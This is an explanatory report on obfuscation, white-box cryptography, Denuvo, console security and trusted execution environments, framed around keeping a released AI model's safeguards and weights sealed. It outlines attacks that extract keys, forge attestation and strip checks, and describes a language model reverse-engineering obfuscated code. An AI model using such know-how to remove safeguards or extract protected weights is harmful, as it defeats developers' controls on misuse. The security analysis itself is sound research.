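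This type of lock is called witness encryption, and it follows from indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker form of obfuscation that Barak and colleagues had also defined. So if iO exists, black-box obfuscation is impossible for a very broad class of programs, at least against attackers with side information. A model that signed its outputs with a built-in secret key could easily belong to this class. In practice, though, an attacker is unlikely to come across such a useful locked message, so the result mainly limits the security that a developer could promise in every setting.

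Side information also matters for how much a security proof guarantees. The original definition requires only that a simulator exists for each attacker, not that anyone can find it. Bitansky and colleagues show that requiring one universal simulator that works from any attacker's code is equivalent to allowing side information, so their impossibility results apply to both.

*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) proved that storing ordinary programs in quantum states cannot protect all of them from inspection by the users who run them, if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers. The approach had seemed promising because reading a quantum state generally disturbs it, which might have stopped users from inspecting the program.

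They followed the 2001 strategy but had to ensure that the attacker could use the quantum state without destroying it. An ordinary program gives a definite output, so the attacker can copy the output and run the computation backwards to restore the state. The step on encrypted data might not be reversible in this way, so they put it last. Ananth and La Placa independently reached a similar result for quantum copy protection, which would let a buyer run a program but not duplicate it.

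### Small neural networks are already too complex

Barak and colleagues found that obfuscating only simple programs does very little to avoid the impossibility result. Their main example of such a program is the constant-depth threshold circuit, which is close to a simple neural network.

A threshold gate multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold. With three inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes the majority vote. With two inputs and the same weights, a threshold of 2 makes it an AND gate and a threshold of 1 makes it an OR gate. A threshold gate is also the simplest kind of artificial neuron. "Constant depth" means the number of layers stays fixed as the inputs get longer, although each layer can grow polynomially wider.

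Such a network can easily do the string comparisons in the unobfuscatable program. The encryption and the functions that supply its random-looking numbers are harder to compute. Naor and Reingold had shown in 1997 how to compute suitable functions with threshold gates in a fixed number of layers, assuming that certain products of two large primes are hard to factor. Barak and colleagues used these functions to fit the entire program into such a network. Under that assumption, no VBB obfuscator works for all neural networks of this simple type, or for any broader class that includes them.

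The proof leaves open whether a developer could obfuscate a particular trained model. The networks in the proof were deliberately built to contain random secrets and tools for computing on encrypted bits. There is no obvious reason why training a network to predict text would produce anything similar, and a developer who wants to protect a model has good reason not to add it.

The definition is of little use for a single fixed program anyway. If P is one known model, the simulator can have a copy of P built in, so even publishing the plain weights would count as perfect obfuscation. VBB security only becomes meaningful for a family of programs, where the same simulator must work for every member. For AI, the family might be all the models a company's training process could produce from different secret data. The 2001 proof does not rule out an obfuscator for that family, but it doesn't help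 find one either.

### What VBB obfuscation can hide

Cryptographers can obfuscate some narrow families of programs. The most familiar is the password check. The program stores the output of a one-way function applied to the password, applies the same function to whatever the user types, and compares the two outputs. Someone who reads the code finds only the stored output. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* notes a small flaw in this method, which is that the program might accept a wrong password if the function maps two inputs to the same output.

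A password check is a point function, which returns a nonzero value on exactly one input. By 2017 cryptographers could also obfuscate versions that return a secret message on that input. C is one of these, so a developer could safely obfuscate C alone, but not C combined with D. Obfuscation doesn't protect weak passwords, because anyone can still run the check on guesses like "password1".

Alagic and colleagues also list compute-and-compare functions, which run a calculation on the input and respond only if the result equals a secret target. The known constructions rely on variants of LWE. Barak mentions another family, conjunctions, which test whether certain bits of the input have certain values.

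Cryptographers call point functions and compute-and-compare functions evasive because almost every input gives zero, so a user who doesn't know the secret learns next to nothing from queries. A language model, by contrast, gives an informative answer to nearly every prompt. These methods might let a developer hide a check for one secret phrase in the gated model, but they would not hide the capable model behind it. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that cryptographers still did not understand well which programs allow VBB obfuscation.

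### The end of software copy protection?

The paper attracted little public notice until March 2002, when a user of the technology site Slashdot called it "the mathematical proof of the impossibility of a software-only DRM system" (sl956, 2002). DRM, or digital rights management, is the industry's term for copy protection. The user named IBM and Intel among the companies that still believed in software-only protection.

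Several commenters thought that this went too far. One pointed out that most functions might still be obfuscatable, even if some are not. He compared the result to the theorem that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still write millions of lines of code that they know will stop, he noted, because they choose to write that kind of program. Another said that film and music companies only want to make copying hard enough to protect their profits. On a cryptography mailing list the same month, a message quoted in *crypto question* (Daw, 2002) also argued that the result need not apply to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice.

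These objections are right about the theorem. The Slashdot post also treated obfuscation and copy protection as the same problem. Even a perfect VBB obfuscator would not stop anyone from copying the obfuscated program and running it elsewhere. One commenter argued that software alone can never distinguish a perfect copy from the original, since both contain the same information. Another replied that the program could check which machine it is on, but admitted that an attacker might fake the machine's identity. People could likewise copy and share a sealed AI model, and the seal would matter only if it kept the safeguards in place.

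Barak responded to the confusion with an essay, *Can We Obfuscate Programs?* (2002), which distinguished well-defined security from "fuzzy" security. Digital signatures have well-defined security. Under the standard definition, an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose must still be unable to forge a signature on any new message, even a meaningless one. Most applications need less than this, but the strict definition lets engineers use signatures without checking whether an unusual message format will break them. A scheme with well-defined security may still lack a proof that it meets the definition, but nobody can prove a scheme secure without first defining exactly what it should do.

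With fuzzy security, an inventor makes vague claims about a method, people rely on it, somebody breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it and the cycle starts again. Barak thought that obfuscation was stuck in this cycle, and that the industry sometimes also tried to outlaw breaking its products. He added that people who practice fuzzy security often keep their methods secret, since they don't know why the methods work and secrecy at least delays the discovery of a flaw. The DVD scheme fits this description closely.

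Barak used an imaginary function called the hopeful adder, which usually returns the sum of two numbers, to explain why software without a precise specification can be useful in ordinary applications but may fail at security. If the adder passes many hours of testing in an application, it will probably work for ordinary users, because their inputs will be much like the testers'. A security product that passes the same tests may still be worthless, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. This is a good reason for caution about safeguards in open-weight models that have only survived a fixed set of attacks.

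The counterexample rules out one natural goal for obfuscation, that if a program is hard to learn from its outputs, nobody should be able to reconstruct its source from the obfuscated version. Barak did not conclude from this that obfuscation was hopeless. Anyone who wanted well-defined obfuscation would need a new goal, weak enough that the counterexample didn't rule it out but strong enough to be useful. iO was one candidate, but in 2002 nobody knew how to build it efficiently or whether it would be useful. In the meantime, companies that sold obfuscated software could offer only fuzzy security.

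## 2002–2026: hidden keys and obfuscated checks in software

In August 2002, a year after the impossibility proof, four engineers at Cloakware, a Canadian software protection company, presented a way to hide an encryption key in a program that runs on an attacker's own computer. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) cited the proof and asked whether it applied to ordinary ciphers. The answer was unknown, so they looked for a defence that would hold for a useful period rather than a perfect long-term one, which they conjectured does not exist.

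Ordinary decryption software exposes its key in memory, as the Blu-ray leaks later showed. Chow and colleagues wanted to stop attackers from publishing a key that would work on other machines, even if those attackers could already decrypt by running the program.

### Folding the key into tables

Their example was AES, the cipher that also protected Blu-ray discs. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes in ten rounds. A typical round combines each byte with a byte derived from the key, replaces the result using a public table called the S-box, and mixes the bytes in groups of four. Chow and colleagues merged the first two operations into one table:

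T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

Here x is a byte of data, k is the key byte and S is the S-box. The operation ⊕ (XOR) flips each bit of x where k has a 1. The program contains T but not k. This alone doesn't protect the key, as the paper points out, because everyone knows the S-box. An attacker can look up T(0), which equals S(k), and read the S-box backwards to find k.

So they also scrambled the numbers that pass from each table to the next. Suppose a toy cipher works on single digits. Its first table adds a secret 4, its second multiplies by 3, and both keep only the last digit, so the input 5 should become 9 and then 7. The designer picks a random shuffle of the ten digits, applies it to every entry in the first table, and rearranges the second table to undo it. The first table might now give 2 instead of 9, but row 2 of the second table holds 7, so the final answer is still right. The first table now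 contains the ten digits in random order, which fits every possible secret equally well.

In general, a step X becomes

X′ = G ∘ X ∘ F⁻¹

which means that the table undoes the previous shuffle F, performs the step, and applies a new shuffle G for the next table to undo. The real design used random shuffles of 4-bit values, along with linear mixing steps that spread each bit over several tables. Chow and colleagues also encoded the input and output of the whole cipher and left other parts of the application to undo these outer encodings. An attacker who copied only the cipher would then have a program that did not compute AES under any key.

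The tables take up 770,048 bytes, compared with 4,352 for a standard fast version, and each encryption needs 3,104 lookups where the standard version needs about 300 operations.

### Why the tables leaked

In the toy cipher, an attacker can get around the shuffle by running both tables together. The input 0 gives 2. An attacker who knows that the second step multiplies by 3 can work out that the secret is 4, the only digit whose triple ends in 2. The shuffle can't prevent this, because it has to cancel out for the program to work.

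The outer encodings ruled out anything so simple against the real design. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, an attack they first presented in 2004, got past them by comparing runs. They treated part of a round as a box with four encoded bytes going in and four coming out. They held three input bytes fixed, ran the fourth through all 256 values and recorded one output byte. Then they changed one of the fixed bytes and made a second table in the same way. Running the second table backwards and then the first cancels everything on the input side, including the key, and leaves

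Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ β)

where Q is the unknown output encoding and β is an unknown constant. Trying all 256 values of the changed byte gives one such function for every possible β. Together, these functions determine Q except for a part that simple linear equations describe, and further comparisons between output bytes give enough equations to solve for the rest.

The attack by Billet and colleagues recovers the whole key from three consecutive rounds in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, which takes about a second at a billion steps a second. Chow and colleagues had examined their tables mostly one type at a time. They had calculated that about 2⁴⁸ different constructions could produce the same table of the weakest type, so an attacker would need about three days just to go through them. That calculation may well be right, but the attack doesn't require that search.

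Designers kept proposing improved versions until at least 2022, and other researchers kept breaking them. At the start of 2023, no published white-box design for a standard cipher remained unbroken.

In 2016 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen showed that an attacker often doesn't need to understand a program's design to extract its hidden key. They borrowed a method from research on smart cards, whose power consumption varies slightly with the data they process. The attacker records the power use while a card encrypts many messages, guesses one byte of the key, predicts an intermediate bit for each message, and checks whether the predictions match the recordings. With software, the attacker can instead record the values the program reads and writes, which are much less noisy than power measurements. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes 4,096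 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole key at once.

Chow and colleagues had considered such attacks but dismissed them because they reasoned that someone who can see every computation has no interest in its power profile. They underestimated how much an attacker gains from automation. Algebraic attacks require an expert to work out each new design, but someone who has no idea how a program works can run the statistical method on it.

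### The WhibOx contests

Companies kept selling white-box products, often with secret designs, which is the fuzzy security Barak had complained about. The organisers of the WhibOx contests wanted to test such designs against skilled attackers. Anyone could submit the C code of a program with a hidden key, and anyone else could download it and try to extract the key. Designers didn't have to explain their methods and could stay anonymous.

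| Year | Hidden secret | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES key | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES key | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signing key | 97 | 2 days at most |
| 2024 | ECDSA signing key | 47 | almost 5 days |

The first contest gave a program n(n+1)/2 points for staying unbroken for n days, according to the WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017). The winners, Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, scored 406 points (28 days), and the runner-up scored 78 (12 days). *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) counted only 13 programs that scored any points. One of the 94 entries was invalid, so the other 80 were broken in less than a day.

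The three winning programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest ended, but attackers broke them 51 days after publication. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) described a refined statistical attack that broke all three.

The later contests switched to ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, and *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (2022) describes the attacks and designs from 2021. ECDSA is an awkward thing to hide. Each signature needs a fresh secret number n, and part of the signature is

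s = (h + rd) / n

where d is the signing key and everyone can calculate h and r. Anyone who learns n for a single signature can rearrange this to find d. A program on the attacker's machine has no source of fresh numbers that the attacker can't watch or control. In 2024 one team, most of whose members worked for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, broke 46 of the 47 entries, according to the WhibOx contest (2024).

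The contest rules made the designers' task harder in some ways. Treff lists limits of 20 megabytes and one second per run, and the programs had to compute the standard cipher, so designers couldn't rely on outer encodings. But the 2024 prizes totaled only $2,000, and the attackers had no commercial reason to hurry.

### Denuvo and the hidden licence check

Game publishers face the problem of the gated model, because a cracker who deletes the check on the player's licence keeps the whole game.

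Denuvo Anti-Tamper, owned by the security company Irdeto, is the best-known attempt to prevent this. It makes the licence checks used by shops such as Steam hard to remove. In outline, when the game first starts, it sends a description of the computer to a server and receives a licence that works only on that computer. Protected parts of the game later read details of the processor and operating system again and combine them with the licence to calculate values that the game needs. On another computer, these values are wrong and the game fails.

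Publishers spread these checks through the code so that a cracker can't remove them all with one deletion. The cracker has to find every check, including any that run only in the last level, and play the game to test the result. But each check takes time to run, and some players believe that Denuvo slows their games down, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

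The time it takes to crack a game protected by Denuvo has varied widely. Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) recorded one of the worst results. *Black Myth: Wukong*, released in 2024, went uncracked for about a year and a half, according to a headline in PCGURU's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026).

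Denuvo's position worsened sharply in late 2025, when crackers found a way to leave its checks in place and feed them false answers. Their bypass installs a driver in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, to intercept the checks and forge the replies. One of the Slashdot commenters had foreseen this kind of forgery in 2002. Users of the bypass have to switch off some of Windows's own defences and trust a stranger's driver, and PCGURU reports that many wouldn't take the risk.

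Those players could turn to voices38, an anonymous cracker who removes Denuvo from games by more traditional means. In early September 2026, voices38 released five cracks at once after a 21-day pause. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, judged that the cracker's tools had become highly effective. Denuvo sued on September 14, listing at least 26 games, including *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Pragmata* and *007 First Light*. All three were released that year, so their protection had lasted less than nine months.

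The suit relies on the US ban on bypassing copy protection and seeks damages and an order that also covers future games. Denuvo doesn't know who voices38 is, but the complaint lists a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts that might lead to a name. "Everything will continue as normal," voices38 wrote on Reddit, and VGC reports that more cracks followed. But DenuvOwO, a group that also released cracks, announced that it was shutting down after Irdeto went to court to identify voices38, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026).

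### What an early crack costs

Most of a game's sales come soon after its release, so publishers keep paying for protection even though it fails. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure what the protection is worth by studying 86 games that used Denuvo and went on sale on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Few publishers release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated relative sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He then compared games cracked at different times. This comparison works only if crack dates are close to random. If crackers cracked the most popular games first, for example, the effect of a crack would be mixed up with that of popularity. Volckmann found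 no trait, including price and user ratings, that predicted a fast crack.

He estimated that a crack reduces revenue by about 19% in each week after it appears. A game cracked in its first week loses about 20% of its total revenue, while one cracked after twelve weeks loses almost nothing because few sales remain. Sources differ on what another figure, 15%, measures. heise online's *Games* gives it as the average loss for cracked games over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. TechSpot describes it as the share of revenue that Denuvo protected across the whole sample.

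The loss from a crack shrinks quickly after release. Suppose an uncracked game would earn $10 million over twelve weeks, with sales falling by a quarter each week, and a crack cuts the remaining revenue by 19%. A crack on release day would cost $1.9 million, a crack after one week $1.4 million, and a crack after six weeks about $290,000.

Reviews and player counts are rough substitutes for sales. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many customers stayed away because of it. KitGuru reports that Denuvo usually survived the first twelve weeks in Volckmann's sample, but the data end well before the 2026 cracks, so this may no longer be true. Still, the basic pattern is believable, and it fits the decisions by Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix to remove Denuvo from games some months after release.

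Delay is worth less to a developer who worries about misuse, because the harm that someone can do with a model doesn't fall by a quarter each week. If the risk stays level for three years, a twelve-week delay prevents less than 8% of the expected harm over that period. Delay is worth more when defenders can use the time, for instance to fix the software flaws that a new model could find, but the protection gives no further benefit once the delay ends.

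### Why streaming services can live with weak locks

Streaming services also protect films in software on many devices. Widevine, Google's system for protecting streamed video, uses white-box cryptography. It benefits from the advice Chow and colleagues gave in 2002 to replace the protected software regularly, so that each version only has to resist attacks for a limited time.

A streaming service's player has to contact the company's servers for every film, so the company can change the keys, send out a new player and refuse to serve the old one. A service that controls its own app or can update a browser component avoids the months of delay that the Blu-ray licensing body faced. Chow and colleagues thought that, with such updates, a crack might work for only part of a book or film.

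As with Blu-ray revocation, a replacement protects only future films, so the same approach would do little for a model that people have already downloaded. Services also limit their losses by sending lower resolutions to devices that rely on software alone and keeping the best picture for devices with secure chips.

### Language models as reverse engineers

All these delays depend on how long a skilled person takes to understand obfuscated code, and language models can now do some of that work. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

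The engineers wrote a small program that accepts only one eight-character password. It scrambles the user's input in four rounds, with keys calculated from a stored number, and compares the result with eight stored bytes. To find the password, Claude had to work out the method and reverse it. The engineers produced 22 versions and obfuscated all but one with Tigress, an academic tool. Claude could examine the code with a professional disassembler and write its own scripts, but it couldn't run the program.

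Two tests hung. Claude solved 8 of the other 20:

| Protection | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 |
| Several layers | 0 of 7 |

The successes cost between $0.43 and $6.00 each and took two to 25 minutes. One technique Claude defeated was virtualization, which translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and supplies an emulator to run them. When the engineers chose the most aggressive settings for six of the versions it had solved, Claude solved them all again, though one cost 4.5 times as much as before. Claude failed against two nested emulators. It decoded the outer one but used up most of its budget doing so.

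The engineers then used Claude to write new obfuscation designed to resist Claude itself. One program wrapped the password check in 100,000 layers of encryption, which a computer unwraps in about 55 milliseconds. Claude worked out the scheme but had to emulate the unwrapping slowly in its own scripts, and ran out of budget after nearly $10. Another program scattered the check over 20 of 3,000 similar functions. Claude solved the first version in under 12 minutes by searching for a pattern shared by all the functions. For the second version, the engineers varied the pattern and added decoys, and Claude failed after 46 minutes and $8.83.

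The evidence on delays is mixed. Simple obfuscation that might once have occupied an expert for hours now delays an attack by only minutes, while heavy obfuscation still defeated this model in this test. That test favoured the defence because the model could not run the program, whereas any real attacker can. Elastic Security Labs expects the advantage of the 100,000 layers to fade once models can run the programs they study. But the test program was tiny compared with a game, which makes the model's successes less impressive. VGC's account gives no sign that AI was behind the Denuvo cracks of 2026.

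The $10 limit matters most for a released AI model. It makes sense for Elastic, which analyses malware in bulk and can't spend much on each sample, but an attacker who wants to unlock one valuable model could spend thousands of times more, add human guidance and share the result with everyone. The defence would also have to work the first time. Claude could not find the password check that Elastic's engineers hid inside an encryption library, even when told to look, but this was their seventh version, and they had improved it by studying how Claude broke the earlier ones.

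## 2005–2026: protection that relies on hardware

Obfuscation, however good, cannot stop a customer from copying a program, restarting it or returning it to an earlier state, because the program is still an ordinary file. If a developer wants a downloaded program to stop after ten uses, the program has to store the count somewhere on the customer's computer. A customer who saves the computer's complete state before the first use can restore it after the tenth, which resets the count to zero even if the customer doesn't know where it was stored. Cryptographers call this rewinding.

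An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend an account after, for example, twenty attempts to get around a refusal. Software alone can't enforce that limit on a downloaded model, because the user can rewind the model to an earlier state and try again as often as they like. Counting uses requires hardware that the user can't reset.

### A memory that answers once

In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum looked for the simplest hardware that could support a one-time program, which runs once, on an input the user chooses, and reveals nothing except the result. They proposed a device called a one-time memory, which stores two keys and does no computation. When the user enters 0 or 1, the device gives out the matching key and flips a tamper-proof bit to record that it has been used. After that it returns only an error.

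The rest of the program is an ordinary file, built with a method called garbled circuits that Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. The developer picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate with input wires A and B and output wire C, the developer publishes four encrypted entries in random order:

- C₀, locked with A₀ and B₀
- C₀, locked with A₀ and B₁
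- C₀, locked with A₁ and B₀
- C₁, locked with A₁ and B₁

A user who wants to compute 1 AND 0 takes A₁ from one device and B₀ from another. Together these keys open a single entry, which contains C₀. In a larger circuit, C₀ would help open an entry for the next gate, and the user couldn't tell whether it stood for 0 or 1. The developer reveals which bits the keys stand for only at the final outputs. Copying the file doesn't let the user run it again on a different input, because that would need keys that the devices no longer give out.

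The existing security proof for Yao's method did not cover this use, because an attacker can query the devices one at a time and choose each input bit after seeing the earlier keys. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed this by adding a random bit to each device, which the device releases with either key. Together, the random bits scramble the program's output, so nobody can read it until they have used every device and thereby committed to a complete input. The new security proof assumes only that one-way functions exist and that the devices work as described.

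The file works only once, and its size grows with the program's running time. A single step of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which produces one short piece of text, would take 20 trillion gates. At 64 bytes per gate, the file would be about 1.3 petabytes. The user also needs one device for each bit of input, or about 48,000 for a 1,000-word prompt.

The main alternative was a shielded processor, an idea from around 1980, which uses a built-in secret key to decrypt and run encrypted instructions. This keeps the program close to its original size and makes it easy to add a counter. But Goldwasser and colleagues objected to how much computation happens inside the shield. The processor uses its secret key at every step, and one leak is enough to expose everything. Their memory never accesses the key that the user didn't choose, so measurements of its power use can't reveal that key. They also thought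 shielded processors were still too expensive to build.

Manufacturers have since built something close to the shielded processor, but nobody sells the simple memory. Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) called the need for special hardware a very big practical limitation and described an attempt to use the security hardware already in phones and cloud services instead.

### Consoles

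Game consoles are the longest public test of sealed computers in customers' homes. The maker wants the console to run only software the maker has approved. In a typical design, the main chip contains a boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon at the factory, which runs first. It checks the maker's digital signature on the next program, which checks the one after that, and so on up to the game. Nobody can alter the boot ROM, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the maker from fixing any flaw found in it later.

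| Console | On sale | Time to a serious break | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | Several months | A secret key crossed between two chips in readable form |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About a year | A software flaw, later patched |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 3 to 4 years | Several flaws, the worst in how Sony signed software |
| Xbox One | 2013 | Over 12 years | A hardware fault forced in the boot ROM |
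| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | About a year | A software flaw in the boot ROM |

The PlayStation 3 failed through the weakness of ECDSA signatures that later troubled designers in the WhibOx contests. Sony used the same secret number n for every signature instead of a fresh one. For two signatures s₁ and s₂ on messages with known values h₁ and h₂, this gives

n = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

and n gives away the signing key. A group called fail0verflow presented this in December 2010. After that, attackers could sign their own software, and the console would accept it as Sony's. No amount of shielding in the chip could have helped, because the mistake was in the signatures that Sony published.

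The Xbox One lasted far longer than the others. According to Pure Xbox (2026), Microsoft's engineers had studied the failures of earlier Xboxes, and Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained the new design in a public talk in 2019. At the RE//verse conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how he had broken it with an exploit called Bliss. He disturbed the chip's power supply at precise moments to make the boot ROM malfunction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes this as the first successful attack on the console's boot ROM. TechSpot compares the exploit to the Reset Glitch Hack, an earlier attack that defeated the Xbox 360.

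Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original version of the console and is too complex for wide use. The Xbox One's protection has held up outstandingly well compared with other copy protection.

Good engineering explains much of the Xbox One's resistance to attack. Microsoft kept the important keys inside the main chip, required signatures on all code, and left no known software bug in the boot ROM. But the Xbox One also gave people fewer reasons to attack it. Anyone can register a developer account and run their own programs on the console, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls a Microsoft developer saying that this was a deliberate deterrent. By contrast, Sony withdrew the option to install Linux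 on the PlayStation 3 in 2010, and fail0verflow blamed that decision for the attention hackers then gave the console. Many Xbox One games were also sold for the PC, where they were easier to pirate. Console makers can also ban modified machines from online play, which many owners would hate to lose.

The hardware engineering carries over to a sealed AI model, but little else does. A person who extracts the weights needs no online service afterwards, and there may be no easier copy to steal. Each console owner has to repeat the modification, while one extracted copy of a model is enough for everyone. Cheng and colleagues list forced hardware faults among the threats to their permission tokens, since a fault at the right moment could make the model accept an invalid token.

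### How a sealed model would run

Data centres have a counterpart to the console chip called the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that runs code and holds data out of reach of the machine's owner. Cloud companies sell TEE-based services under the name "confidential computing". Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. These systems cover the processor and encrypt data in the server's main memory. But most of a language model's computation runs on graphics chips (GPUs), so Nvidia added its own version, starting with the Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes.

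The usual purpose is to protect a customer's data from the cloud company. A developer can turn the arrangement round to protect a model from the customer who runs it:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Anyone can download it, but nobody can use it yet.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine with the developer's approved software. The processor records a fingerprint of what it loaded, called the launch measurement.
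3. The processor signs a report that contains this measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signatures and the measurement. If they are right, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted connection. The customer sends prompts and gets answers.

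In principle, this protects the gated model from the start of the report. The approved software can include both the check H and the filters. If a customer deletes either, the launch measurement changes and the developer's server doesn't send the key. The software can also count uses, if it keeps the count on the developer's server or in hardware that the customer can't roll back.

Everything depends on step 4, but attestation proves less than it may seem to. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can silently divert such a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none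 prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. The checks cover the software a server runs but not its location, which is very important to a developer about to release a key, because the same genuine chip might be in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench.

### What attackers have extracted

Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, researchers published several attacks on these chips that need only cheap equipment. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory.

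| Attack | Chips | Result | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected data | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Attestation keys | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys from a protected AMD machine | Under $1,000 |
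| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, private memory and forged attestation | $159 in parts |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing private memory, forged attestation | None |

KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM, had already published a related attack in 2024, which Intel and AMD had fixed in software. Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed. According to Particle News, an attacker with the keys from WireTap could impersonate genuine Intel hardware.

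TEE.fail did the most damage to the idea of a sealed model. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, write that earlier research had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000. They did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. They obtained the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for any software on any processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that they made a report with nonsensical measurements, which still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run AI workloads without protection while still passing the checks. In the five steps above, the developer's server would have sent the key to an unprotected machine.

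*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by changing what a protected machine does. It exploited the fact that the processor can't tell whether encrypted data in memory is current or out of date. On Intel TDX, the attack overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine the attackers controlled, so that a program with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. Intel's stronger protection mode stops some of the attacks on other people's virtual machines but not this forgery. That leaves an AI developer exposed, because a customer who wants the weights already controls the virtual machine and only needs it to pass as the approved one.

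Installing an interposer takes only minutes, but somebody has to open the server, which software attacks don't require. *Mior* (2026) describes how whoever controls an AMD server's software can leave its memory protection switched off without failing the startup checks. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 conference, reports that privileged software can recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD and Intel can sometimes fix such flaws with updates, so these flaws may not last as long as the physical ones, although an update can't protect a model that an attacker has already copied.

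Researchers have taken model weights as well as keys from TEEs. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered weights by watching how encrypted memory changed.

### The attacker the vendors leave out

Intel and AMD did not dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

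The weakness came from Intel's decision to protect more memory. Its earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. To reach the terabyte that servers need, Intel used encryption that always gives the same result for the same data at the same memory address, and dropped the check that data is current. A large language model needs hundreds of gigabytes or more, so it needs the weaker design that covers more memory.

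The vendors' position is reasonable for a data centre, where guards and locked racks keep strangers away from the servers and the customer can choose an operator with a reputation to lose. But it means these chips cannot protect a model that anyone can download, because the attacker then owns the machine and can open it at any time.

Some blockchain projects let anyone join a network from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation, and many argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratories. One of them, Secret, kept the same master key in the TEE of every participating machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the entire network. A published model with one decryption key would have the same weakness. If 10,000 customers ran it, compromising any one of their machines would be enough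 to expose the weights. As with leaked disc keys, revocation would protect only later models.

After the attack, several of these projects began checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accepting only processors whose location they had verified. Both measures are sensible, but by adopting them the projects gave up on the idea that anyone can run the software on their own hardware.

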